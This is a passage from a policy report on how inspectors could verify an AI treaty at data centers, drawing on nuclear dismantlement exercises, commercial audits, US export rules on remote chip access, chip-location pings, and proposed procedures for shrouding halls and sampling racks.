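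The hosts refused to provide maps or details of the weapon's container. They allowed two visits, each limited to four inspectors and 75 minutes. The official reason was explosives and radiation safety, but smaller and shorter visits were also easier to control. The two sides then discovered that they had different definitions of "facility". The inspectors thought they had 75 minutes in the room with the container, but the hosts had started counting at the entrance to the building, where everyone had to change into protective clothing.

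If a host applied those limits to one of the invented facility's halls, eight inspectors would have a combined 600 minutes of working time. Even if each worked alone, they would have 103 seconds per rack, minus any time lost at the security gate. That would be enough time to count the racks but not to open many of them.

The most useful idea from 2010 was a way to trust equipment supplied by the other side. The hosts offered a batch of seals, and the inspectors picked two sets at random. They took one set away to test destructively and were meant to keep the other in view until it was used on the container. The hosts could not predict the choice, as with random selective access to rooms. However, both teams lost sight of the second set for part of the journey, which undid some of the benefit. Data center inspectors could choose power sensors or cables the same way, but they would need to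 carry them to the hall in a sealed bag or box.

The inspectors in the 2010 exercise met their objectives but were much less confident in their findings than inspectors in the earlier exercises. The organizers concluded that a cooperative host can raise confidence. This is plausible, but the 2009 and 2010 exercises also differed in site, task and players, and more confident inspectors don't necessarily catch more cheating. Relations became friendlier during the 2009 inspection, which could make inspectors less alert.

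By 2015 the partners in the UK-Norway Initiative were relying less on goodwill. Their *Further Research into the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2015) argues that only agreed, unambiguous procedures can guard against a change in either side's behavior. They expect inspectors to need several visits before the procedures are ready, and think improvised visits would achieve little because a nervous host would restrict them heavily. They also distinguish trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, a judgment based on evidence. Rivals who trust each other very little could still be confident that they would notice cheating, and an AI agreement between the United States and China would have to achieve this.

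Six student exercises, run with King's College London from 2013, explored how inspectors gain and lose confidence. The organizers gave the students fixed access rules and full briefings so that confusion about the scenario would not distort the results. In a separate exercise in 2010 and 2011, the United States and Britain played two fictional nuclear powers. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how the teams negotiated the equipment and then the detailed procedures before anyone visited. FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* notes that the players' confidence was still easily disrupted.

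### Forty inspectors in Jordan

The organization preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban has run much larger exercises. In late 2014 it took about 150 tonnes of equipment to an area near the Dead Sea in Jordan. A team of up to 40 inspectors searched for signs of an underground nuclear explosion in the fictional state of Maridia, while a control team gave them simulated evidence. The inspectors used 15 of the 17 techniques that the treaty allows and had to negotiate with the host over places where it wanted to limit access.

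The organization had held a full-scale exercise in Kazakhstan in 2008, used its lessons to revise equipment and procedures, and then tested the parts in three smaller exercises before combining them in Jordan. Afterwards it turned the evaluators' findings into a multi-year action plan. An AI verification body could also run smaller exercises first, such as counting chips in a single row before it attempts four halls.

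In October 2017, the United States, Britain, Norway and Sweden held the LETTERPRESS exercise to explore the practical problems of checking declarations about nuclear weapons. It took place at RAF Honington, which ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017) describes as a former weapons base. In a statement to a 2019 treaty meeting, quoted in Hiroshima for Peace's *Verifications of Nuclear Weapons Reductions*, the four governments said the lessons covered technology, procedures and running multinational teams. They then split the follow-up work into verification strategies and verification technologies.

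The planners wanted an exercise they could repeat. In *An Overview of Chain of Custody Options for LETTERPRESS*, Smartt describes five working groups that shared this goal, covering management, protocol, simulation, technology and training. Repetition matters because a single run can't show whether a result came from the procedure or the participants. If three teams inspected the same data hall under the same rules and all missed the same false wall, the rules would probably be at fault.

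### An unsealed container in Jülich

France and Germany organized the first Nuclear Disarmament Verification exercise, or NuDiVe, in September 2019. Inspectors had to establish that a fictional state had dismantled a warhead without diverting any of its nuclear material. *Moving From Paper To Practice In Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (Niemeyer, Geisel-Brinck and colleagues, 2020) concluded that countries with and without nuclear weapons could do this work together. But the evaluators wanted more flexible procedures and complained about the time spent on seals.

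For the second exercise, in April 2022, the organizers added a one-page flow chart and a checklist to the long written procedures and let the team leaders agree to change the order of steps, according to Universität Hamburg's *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*. A camera that detects gamma radiation replaced much of the slow sweeping with handheld detectors. To protect inspection files, the teams computed a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and read it out to the inspectors' office.

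Inspectors and hosts almost immediately argued over the checklist, which allowed only one inspector for some tasks where the full procedures allowed two. Inspectors were overheating in their protective suits, and some felt dizzy, so they asked for a second person. The hosts offered one of their own staff to monitor the inspector's health. The inspectors refused, because a host could not back up an inspector's account in a dispute. Eventually the hosts allowed a "floating" inspector who could observe and give an opinion but not do inspection work.

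The hosts refused to negotiate how many of their own people were in the room. At one point, as many as six of them surrounded a single inspector. Some were technicians operating specialized equipment, but they wore the same red shirts as the other hosts and sometimes helped guard the inspectors. The host had too few escorts in 2009, but in this exercise it had so many that one person could not keep track of them. A data center procedure should therefore set the number of people each side may have for each task, and include technicians in that number.

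On the fourth day the hosts dismantled the mock warhead out of the inspectors' sight. They were then supposed to put an electronic seal on the container of nuclear material in the same room. The hosts wrongly believed that the only laptop that could activate the seal had to stay in the equipment room, so they proposed moving the container there. The inspector present agreed without asking the team leader, although nobody had checked the equipment room for hidden radioactive material or secret exits.

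Universität Hamburg's *Supplement to the Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* contains both teams' reports. The hosts wrote that the inspectors had never lost sight of the container, but when the inspectors reviewed the camera footage, they saw that it had been left unattended while one inspector talked to several hosts in the hallway. A host came in, rummaged in a box and left. Later, while the inspector was busy with the seal, the same host leaned over the open container.

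A second inspector then arrived and cleared the room, but the only camera with a view of the container went blank for about 20 minutes. The terminal for the seal also failed, and the hosts brought in an unapproved replacement. By the time the inspectors understood the problem, the container had left the building on a cart that they had never checked separately.

The hosts called the move a misunderstanding and were confident that no material could have gone missing. The inspectors had no proof that any had, but they refused to confirm the dismantlement. They were right to refuse, since they could not rule out a diversion. The incident also shows that an honest host can fail an inspection through carelessness, and an AI treaty would need a way to handle such failures without accusing the host.

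In a data center, inspectors could sometimes fix a problem by repeating the work. If an escort moves a tray before they have read its serial number, they can count the row again. But they can't retake power readings that were missed. If the invented facility lost 20 minutes of readings from all its chips, 33,600 chip-hours would be unaccounted for, about 12% of a training run at the draft treaty's threshold. Using overlapping meters with separate power supplies would be better than arguing afterwards about what happened during a gap.

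In another mistake at Jülich, the hosts agreed to copy files onto a storage device that the inspectors had brought. The organizers called this a serious breach, because connecting an unapproved device endangered the software on the terminal. The same mistake would be even more dangerous in an AI data center, where the device could introduce malicious software or be used to take a model out, since a terabyte of weights fits on a pocket-sized drive.

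The evaluators blamed much of the trouble on poor preparation. The pandemic had prevented the teams from meeting beforehand, and several players were new to verification. Some equipment arrived too late for a dry run. One radiation instrument had shaken loose in so many places that its operators had to reassemble it. The evaluators recommended that inspectors always work in pairs, that team leaders approve every decision made in the secure area, and that the full procedures override the checklist. They also recommended a controller who could step in when players departed from the plan.

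The organizers thought that the inspection might have been "a full success" if someone had intervened, as the last recommendation proposes, but then nobody would have learned how the procedure failed. A real inspection has no controller to stop a host from wheeling a container into the wrong room. In a rehearsal, the controller should step in only for safety or to protect real secrets.

### Confirming that something is absent

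In the Menzingen experiment in Switzerland, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and Swiss and American partners tested whether inspectors could do an easier task, confirming that a former missile base held no nuclear weapons. They measured radiation from containers large enough to hold one. The containers held other things, so the readings could not reveal a weapon design and the host had less to protect.

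A data center host could similarly prove that a covered cabinet contains no AI chips without revealing what it does contain. The measurement would be harder, because plutonium gives off radiation all the time and a chip that is switched off gives off nothing comparable. Inspectors would probably have to open the cabinet or scan it.

### What a cooperative game could not test

In the UK–Norway and Jülich exercises, the organizers wanted to see whether the procedures worked, and the hosts tried to show that they were complying. The 2010 host was obstructive but not hiding a violation. After the 2009 inspection, the players identified several moments when the host could have diverted material or fooled the inspectors. They doubted that a real host would take the risk, since it could not have predicted those opportunities. But a state with months to prepare could create similar opportunities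 itself.

The confidence that inspectors reported can't be converted into a detection rate. To measure that rate, organizers would have to hide racks in some runs and not in others. The 1967 American field test FT-34 did include deliberate hiding, but the better-documented exercises of the past two decades offer little evidence of this kind. The UK-Norway Initiative called for a way to measure confidence.

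The players also didn't risk sanctions, a lost contract or a prison sentence. In 2022 the two teams ate in the same cafeteria at separate tables, partly to encourage trust. An inspector under pressure from a government might judge a blank camera more harshly or more leniently than the players did.

These exercises provide even less evidence about leaks. Torland was satisfied in 2009 that it had protected its secrets, but the Odin bomb was a cobalt source with an invented history, so there was no weapon design for an inspector to work out. In 2010, the British used a building unconnected with dismantling real warheads. Checks on notepads and phones showed that hosts could enforce the rules, but not how much a skilled observer could have learned from a working site while obeying them.

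## What do commercial audits and export checks of data centers already establish?

Commercial auditors already visit working data centers that have real secrets to protect, whereas most hosts in the mock inspections had only invented ones. A hospital that rents servers, for example, can't inspect the building itself, so it asks the operator for an outside auditor's report. Governments also inspect some technology providers under financial law, and they check whether exported chips are still where the buyer said they would be.

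### What an auditor sees

Cloud customers, especially American ones, often ask for a SOC 2 report, which an accounting firm writes under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The operator hires and pays the firm, decides which services and buildings the audit covers, and lists its security procedures, called controls, such as a rule that a manager must approve every new badge. In a Type I audit, the accountants judge whether the controls are well designed on a single date. In a Type II audit, they also test whether staff followed the controls over a period of usually three to twelve months.

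The auditors interview employees, watch them work and read records. At a data center, they may walk through the halls, try the doors and check the cameras. They ask for lists of badge holders, repairs and software changes, then pick some entries and request the paperwork for each. For a control that staff use many times a day, a common sample size is 25 entries. The operator supplies these lists, so a careful auditor checks that they are complete before sampling, for instance by watching an employee run the search that produces them.

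A sample of that size is good at catching sloppiness but much worse at catching a rare, deliberate violation. If staff skipped the approval for 10% of badges, 25 random picks would have a 93% chance of including at least one bad case. If one of the 1,400 racks in the invented facility were a dummy, 25 random picks would have less than a 2% chance of including it. With 14 dummies, enough to hide about 1,000 missing chips, the chance of picking at least one would be 22%.

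In the finished report, the operator's managers state that their description is accurate and that the controls worked. The auditors give an opinion on those claims with "reasonable assurance" rather than certainty. They also list their tests and any exceptions they found, and their opinion can be favorable even with several exceptions. Customers and prospective customers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read the report.

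Hardly any of this bears on the three facts an AI inspector would want. If the operator lists its hardware inventory as a control, the auditors may compare some serial numbers with the hardware in the racks. They might also look at usage records or a contractor's certificate for destroyed drives. But customers rarely need to know whether another customer's chips are training a model, so nobody pays the auditors to find out. The operator can also leave an entire hall outside the audit's scope.

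ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company seeking certification defines the scope, pays a certification body and explains which of the standard's 93 listed controls it has left out. The auditors read the company's documents, then visit to check whether staff follow them. A certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit in each of the years between full audits. Outsiders can usually see the certificate, which describes the scope in a line or two, but not the detailed report, which the company keeps.

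Certification bodies follow a separate standard, ISO/IEC 27006, with a rule that AI inspectors could borrow. Before an audit, they must ask whether the company will withhold any records because they are too sensitive, then decide whether they can audit adequately without them. If they can't, the audit has to wait until the company agrees to suitable access. Under the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, a team that can't see enough goes ahead and reports the problem afterwards. Settling access beforehand makes sense for a scheduled visit, but in a surprise inspection it would give the host an easy way to delay.

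The Uptime Institute, a private company, certifies data centers' power and cooling on a scale of four tiers. At Tier III, staff can take any piece of power or cooling equipment out of service without shutting down the computers. At Tier IV, the site must also keep running through a fault. The owner chooses the tier and pays for the review. The institute's engineers certify the drawings and the finished building separately. To certify the building, they watch staff switch off equipment and simulate failures. An owner can therefore hold a certificate for the drawings without having proved that the building matches them.

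The demonstrations would be more useful to AI inspectors than the ratings, which cover neither chips nor workloads. Inspectors who doubted a wiring diagram could ask staff to disconnect part of the network, then watch what stopped working. An operator would be reluctant to do this while customers' jobs were running, so the inspectors and the operator would have to agree on a quiet period or a small group of racks.

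### Companies that passed their audits

In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the digital certificates browsers use to recognize genuine websites. Its auditor, PwC, had certified it against a European standard for such companies. The security firm Fox-IT later found that one weak password could open all its certificate-issuing servers, and that its public web servers ran outdated software. The hackers had issued more than 500 false certificates. Someone used one of them to intercept Google traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

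The commercial arrangement was much the same as for SOC 2 or ISO 27001, though the standard was different. The company paid an auditor to check that it had suitable procedures, and customers took the certificate as proof that its systems were secure. Governments could make the same mistake under an AI treaty if they took a clean report on a host's record-keeping as evidence that it had no secret training run.

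Auditors can be dishonest too. In 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission barred the accounting firm BF Borgers from working for listed companies after finding that more than 1,500 filings included its deficient audits and reviews. Staff had copied the previous year's working papers and changed the dates. These were financial audits, but accounting firms also issue SOC 2 reports, and a customer who sees only the final report would struggle to spot similar fraud.

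### Inspectors with legal powers

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025, gives financial supervisors much stronger powers over technology companies that banks and insurers depend on. In November 2025, supervisors designated 19 providers as critical, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Supervisors can demand documents from these companies, question their staff, enter their premises, and seal rooms or records during an inspection. They normally give notice, but they can arrive without it if a warning would defeat the purpose of the visit. A provider that refuses to cooperate risks a penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. For a company with annual sales of $100 billion, the maximum total would be about $500 million.

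These powers are weaker outside the EU, where supervisors can inspect a site only if the provider consents and the other country's authorities do not object. An AI treaty would have to solve this problem at the outset, because its inspectors would always be working in a foreign country.

DORA also requires banks to put audit rights into their contracts for critical services. If an audit would affect the provider's other customers, the bank and the provider can agree on another form of assurance. This resembles the chemical treaty's rule on covered equipment, and it applies to buildings where many companies share the same machines. But supervisors and providers both want the service to keep running, so while a provider may hide an embarrassing weakness, it has little reason to build a secret data hall to deceive a bank regulator.

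US export inspectors have to be more suspicious than commercial auditors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, can ask to visit a foreign buyer before approving a license or after the goods arrive. On a visit after shipment, an officer asks to see the equipment, compares it with the export records and asks who uses it. If prosecutors are right, the replica servers in the Super Micro case were meant to pass this sort of check.

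BIS can't force its way into a foreign building. In China, its officers need the commerce ministry's cooperation. Under a policy from October 2022, if a host government holds up a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to buy. After another 60 days, it can move the buyer to the Entity List, which can cut off supplies almost entirely. The threat works because the buyer wants more American goods, but a 60-day delay also gives the buyer enough time to empty the building.

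| Check | Who sets the scope | Who pays | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Operator | Operator | Customers, usually under a confidentiality agreement |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Operator | Operator | Public sees the certificate, operator keeps the report |
| Uptime tier | Owner chooses the tier | Owner | Institute publishes a list of awards |
| DORA inspection | Supervisors, within the law | Provider, through annual fees | Supervisors and the provider |
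| US end-use check | Commerce Department | US government | US government, which publishes its lists of restricted buyers |

### The remote-access rule

Export checks used to cover only where a chip was located. A Chinese company that couldn't import an advanced chip could rent one in another country over the internet. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion that put cloud computing outside the export rules. BIS confirmed that position in 2014. In January 2026, the US government set narrower conditions for certain chips sold to China itself, including a requirement that the recipient screen remote users (Federal Register, 2026).

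The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the general policy in November 2026, when it filed a new rule on the 16th that took effect on the 19th. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used a procedure that let it impose the 132-page rule without prior notice or comment. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. "Super intelligence" in the title is the Trump administration's official term for AI.

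*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center that will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement applies when the exporter knows about the intended use, and under US export law exporters can't avoid it by deliberately ignoring warning signs. Chip sellers and data centers must investigate their customers, including their indirect owners. BIS will decide on license applications case by case.

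Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. If the chips in the invented facility ran at H100 speed, 11 of its 1,400 racks would reach the threshold. An operator would have to know who really controls a customer that rents less than 1% of the site.

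The threshold would still be much too high for a treaty that banned large training runs. With 760 H100s and perfect scaling, a customer could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 15 days. BIS set the threshold for a different purpose, so a host could comply with American export law and still break the treaty.

Data centers count together toward the threshold if their operator networks them to share work as a unified whole, so a customer can't avoid it by splitting an order between two connected sites. The rule also covers a data center that starts serving a restricted customer after the chips arrive. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the chips that serve these customers from the rest. If they did, inspectors could concentrate on one part of a building without disturbing other customers.

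The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. This exemption depends on what the customer runs. An operator can use company records to check who owns a customer, but not whether the customer is ranking videos or training a language model on the same chips. BIS has therefore created a practical need for workload checks well before any AI treaty exists.

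The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also extended its license requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a higher risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. BIS officials say they may penalize countries that tolerate evasion, for instance with import restrictions. Data centers that already served restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days from November 19 to get a license. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027.

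### NVIDIA starts checking its customers

On November 30, NVIDIA announced that it would apply the remote-access rule worldwide. It will also require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers can use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. NVIDIA introduced the software in 2025, and it covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, about as many as the invented facility contains.

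NVIDIA also said it would "continue" to visit customers after shipment to confirm that its products are where they should be. The on-site checks therefore predate the new software requirement. The company has also set up a national security team and is hiring a chief compliance officer, who will report to the chief executive and the board.

NVIDIA announced the new policy a day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress over reports that its most advanced chips had reached China. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the policy is a shift from NVIDIA's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

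NVIDIA offers Fleet Intelligence for free and also as an open-source project. It reportedly lets operators see all their GPUs in one place, monitor their health and check their integrity with cryptography (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling In New Compliance Push*). A cryptographic check is better than reading stickers because an empty box with a copied serial number can't pass it. But the tool covers only chips that an operator has connected to it, so a host could enroll all 100,800 declared chips in the invented facility and keep another thousand behind a locked door.

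Customers have a strong incentive to accept Fleet Intelligence. Martin interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server company with a regional base in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the new rules would slow down honest customers, but said his company would adopt the tool if doing so helped it get chips. NVIDIA can ask for monitoring because customers badly want its chips. An inspector would have less leverage over a government whose companies already own enough chips or can make their own.

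### How closely a signal can locate a chip

In *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examine ways to locate exported chips. They favor a system based on pings, short messages that a server at a known location sends to a chip. The server times the reply and calculates how far away the chip could be. The researchers consider this more robust than video inspections, inventory software or asking owners to mail chips in, and cheaper than physical visits as the number of chips grows.

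Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches the server in two milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometers, because the signal has to travel both ways. The chip is probably closer, since cables rarely run straight and equipment adds delay. A host can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but it can't speed up the signal to make the chip seem closer.

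A ping can therefore provide good evidence that a chip is not on another continent, but it is poor at distinguishing nearby locations. For example, Singapore and the Malaysian state of Johor both have many data centers, and the strait between them is only about a kilometer wide at its narrowest. Pings from a distant server could not distinguish the four halls of the invented facility. The result also depends on the chip's secret key staying inside the chip, because if someone extracted it, another machine at the declared site could answer in the chip's place.

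CSET warns that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. It expects the checks to make smuggling more expensive and to generate leads for physical inspectors to follow up. The same division of labor would be sensible for a treaty. If a chip from one of the declared racks responded from 500 kilometers away, or stopped responding, inspectors would know which rack to look at first.

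CSET recommends that a single organization keep track of where every chip should be, even after several resales. It also recommends that a trusted third party, certified by BIS, run the servers to avoid possible conflicts of interest. NVIDIA's arrangement falls short of this because the company that sells the chips also supplies the software and visits the customers. NVIDIA could lose sales if it finds a smuggler, although it could also face penalties for missing one.

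### Why a friendly auditor is a weak precedent

Commercial audits suggest that some outsiders can safely enter an AI data center. Operators already escort auditors, limit what they copy and let them choose records to examine. Many operators have staff whose job is to collect evidence for auditors, and who would be obvious candidates for a host team in a mock inspection.

An operator trusts its commercial auditors partly because it chose them. An auditing firm that leaked the operator's secrets could lose its business and face a lawsuit, whereas a rival government might reward its inspector for the same leak. Years of audits without a publicized theft of model weights are therefore weak evidence about how safe an inspection by a rival government would be.

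Audit findings are also less reliable because an auditor who is too strict may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. SOC 2 auditors are supposed to be skeptical, but they rely on written statements from managers and expect most employees to tell the truth. A state that wanted to hide a training run could order the managers to lie, forge the supporting records and pressure a local auditing firm. End-use checks do assume that a buyer may be cheating, but an officer who looks at a few servers would struggle to detect it if the host government were helping the buyer.

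An AI agreement could keep the auditors' methods but change who controls them. The treaty would define which halls are in scope, an international body would pay the inspectors, and the inspectors would draw their own random sample. That sample would also have to be large enough to detect the violation they were looking for. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 14 dummy racks in the hypothetical facility, they would have to examine about 270 racks rather than 25.

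Old audit reports could help inspectors decide where to look. An operator writes the system description in its SOC 2 report for customers, often long before it knows that a treaty inspector will read it. If last year's description covered four halls and this year's declaration covers three, the inspectors should ask what happened to the fourth.

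## How could a data hall be shrouded and the inspectors' route arranged?

No existing treaty was written for AI data centers. The closest models are the treaties under which the United States and Russia counted each other's missiles. New START, which expired in February 2026, gave each country up to 18 inspections a year. Wasil and colleagues see these limited, highly structured visits as a suggestive precedent for data centers. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that states let inspectors come physically close to nuclear secrets, and that the two superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

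Companies may be harder to persuade. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the American pharmaceutical industry, afraid of losing trade secrets, lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspectors.

Much of a visit to the invented facility could follow the rules for missile and chemical inspections. Those rules weren't written for rented racks or chips that fit in a backpack, so the notice periods, the treatment of each object and the rules for customers are untested proposals.

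### What a host could change before inspectors arrive

An inspection starts with a call naming the site. Suppose the host has 50 people who can each unplug a cable every 30 seconds, and five crews that can each disconnect a rack and wheel it out in two hours.

| Fact to check | What the host could change | Time needed | Proposed notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload type | Stop a banned job and start a permitted one | Seconds | No notice is short enough, so instruments or logs must run between visits |
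| Cluster configuration | Unplug all 25,200 interconnect ports in one hall | About 4 hours | 2 hours, with seals on the cables between halls |
| Chip count | Remove 14 racks, or empty a whole hall | About 6 hours, or 6 days | 24 hours if both sides can watch the doors, otherwise 2 |

A host could not rewire a whole hall in two hours. But if it had illegally joined two halls, it might need to pull only 500 cables to disconnect them, which would take five minutes. Inspectors should therefore leave seals on the cable ducts between halls after each visit.

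Inspectors can give more notice of a chip count if nobody can move chips in the meantime. Once inspectors named a base, New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* gave the host one hour to stop removing missiles, along with any closed vehicle or covered object large enough to hold one. The host also couldn't start installing or removing warheads. A data center version would ban moving chips, changing cables and deleting scheduler records. New START made an exception for emergencies. A site with 25,200 trays would also need an exception for ordinary repairs, with staff keeping the broken parts for inspectors to see.

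The freeze should apply to deliveries too. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can search vehicles leaving a site but not those arriving, which makes sense if the host is trying to get rid of something. But a data center host that had secretly sent a thousand chips elsewhere would want to borrow replacements before the count.

Someone has to check that the host obeys the freeze. Scher and Thiergart propose that both sides monitor the entrances, and think existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if the two sides shared them. Aarne's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (2025) suggests tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could access and door controls whose records they could verify. Without such a system, 24 hours' notice would be far too long. Visits to check wiring would need the two-hour limit even with one, so some inspectors would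 have to live nearby.

### Covering the hall

On a counting visit, the inspectors would name a hall only after they arrived. If 20 staff each took five minutes per rack, they could shroud one hall in about an hour and a half, but all four would take nearly six hours. The host can therefore save work by waiting until the hall is named, then shrouding it while most of the inspectors attend the briefing.

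Two inspectors should skip the briefing and watch the hall's doors. New START had a similar procedure for when the host moved an object out of the inspectors' sight to prepare it for a radiation check. Inspectors could first look around the room for similar objects, then watch or seal every exit. Watching the hall's doors would stop staff from removing a rack under the pretext of covering it, though they could still change a switch setting.

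Staff would first remove papers, laptops and loose drives, and wipe the whiteboards. The rest of the hall needs more selective treatment.

| Object | Proposed treatment | Secret protected | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens | Switch off, except one agreed status display | Code, customer data, job names | Most signs of current activity |
| Asset labels | Cover names, leave serial numbers visible | Customer identities | Who uses each rack |
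| Customer cages | Remove signs, cover the sides, leave a clear view from the door | Customer identities, equipment layout | Close view of racks and added equipment |
| Patch panels (where cables meet) | Leave ports and cables visible, put numbers over the labels | Network addresses, customer names | Where each cable goes, unless staff trace it |
| Custom boards | Keep covered inside closed trays | Chip and board design | Chip model and number of chips per tray |
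| Cooling equipment | Leave pipes visible, cover gauges | Hour-by-hour activity | Whether the racks are busy |
| Security systems | Leave doors and cameras visible, cover keypads and guards' screens | Access codes, blind spots | Whether the host's cameras cover every exit |

Inspectors lose almost no information when a customer's name is covered, as long as they can still read the serial number. Covering a custom board hides much more, because inspectors then can't tell whether the tray holds the declared chip or a faster one. Cooling pipes are worth leaving visible, even though they reveal how densely the operator packs its chips, because pipes much larger than the declared chips need would be a reason to look for more chips.

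The host can keep its camera footage private if the inspectors have their own cameras. Scher and Thiergart consider this more likely than hosts sharing their footage. They want the inspectors' cameras to point at the chips, to catch anyone adding, removing or altering them.

Cloth sheets would be a bad choice for most of the shrouding because they could block the airflow that cools parts of the rack, hide a smoke detector or catch in a fan. Stickers over labels and rigid vented panels would be safer. The host could install many of them permanently, which would also make it easier to meet a two-hour call.

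### The map and the walk

At chemical plants in India, the briefing covers the site's activities and equipment, safety, access restrictions and confidentiality rules, according to the NACWC, the country's authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. In a data center, the host would also give inspectors a map showing walls, doors, cages and cable ducts, with each rack labeled by number instead of by customer name.

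New START required site diagrams drawn to scale, with every road and rail entrance marked. If the host had put up a new building for missiles, it had to give the inspectors an updated diagram, and they recorded in their report that they had received it. The inspectors also brought two 30-meter measuring tapes. In a data hall, inspectors could use a tape to find a false wall. If the hall measures 60 meters on the outside but the rows, aisles and walls add up to only 54, the host would have to explain the six-meter difference.

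A map isn't enough to plan a visit in detail. Høibråten (2011), in *NWS and NNWS*, drew this lesson from the 2009 UK–Norway exercise, where the inspectors had relied partly on drawings. A short walk through the hall before the teams settle the plan would help.

At the entrance, the inspectors would hand over their phones and watches and pass through a metal detector, as inspectors did in Norway. They would then follow a marked route past every rack. At five seconds per rack, this would take about half an hour, so there is little reason to skip any.

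Under START, New START's predecessor, the escort chose where inspectors stood, but they had to be able to see the whole interior from there, according to the US State Department's *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles*. The same rule would work for aisles and cages. The host could keep inspectors away from a sensitive cabinet as long as they could still see the whole aisle or cage.

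Conversations between inspectors and staff also need rules. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*, inspectors may interview any member of staff with a host representative present. If the host calls a question irrelevant and the lead inspector disagrees, the inspector puts the question in writing, and the report can mention a refusal to answer. A data center host could also appoint a few people to answer questions along the route and keep its researchers out of the building on the day of the inspection.

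Some halls may be too sensitive for inspectors to enter, even with shrouding and a planned route. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access at such sites, which makes sense only if the monitoring works.

### Choosing racks when several customers share a hall

After the walk, the inspectors would choose some racks for a closer look. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests limiting inspections to randomly chosen chips or racks, to check that nobody has tampered with remote monitoring.

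The host needs to know that the choice of rack is random, because an inspector might prefer the racks of a defense ministry. The two sides could each write down a number in secret, then add the numbers and divide the sum by 350. The remainder would determine the rack, and neither side could control it.

Suppose one customer rents 290 racks in the hall, another 50 and a third ten. If the inspectors drew 20 racks at random from the whole hall, they would have a 55% chance of missing the smallest customer. A host that knew this might put a violation among that customer's racks. The inspectors could instead draw at least two racks from each numbered cage, then fill the rest of the sample from the whole hall. They would learn how many racks were in each cage, but not who rented them.

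Customers should not have a veto, but they could choose between acceptable methods, and the operator could write this into their contracts. For example, a customer could move its work to other chips before staff open the rack, while an inspector watches to confirm that the rack stays in place. This method would work for counting chips but not for finding out what they had been doing.

### Opening a rack without stopping the hall

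Chemical inspectors are not allowed to operate the plant they visit. They ask staff to do it, and staff comply as far as they can. The same rule would suit a data center, where an inspector who pulled the wrong tray could crash a job running on thousands of chips.

Little computing would be lost if staff moved the work first. Taking 20 racks out of service for two hours would use 2,880 chip-hours, about 0.1% of what the invented facility provides in a day. The preparation and the risk of a mistake would be bigger burdens. Høibråten found that hosting inspectors significantly disrupted normal operations, and that health and safety rules were often the main limit on the inspectors.

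Data halls have real hazards, including high currents, loud fans and racks that weigh more than a tonne, and a host could use these as excuses to deny access. The two sides should therefore agree on the safety rules before the first visit. If the host then adds a new rule at the door of a particular cage, the inspectors should record it as a refusal unless there is an obvious emergency.

Høibråten advises hosts to settle disputes in a negotiating room, to save time inside the facility. In a data hall, at least two inspectors should stay with the disputed rack while their leader negotiates, so that the host can't empty the room by starting an argument. If the talks fail, under the chemical rules inspectors may ask for a photograph of the object and must report the unresolved question to headquarters immediately.

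### A cover can hide a violation too

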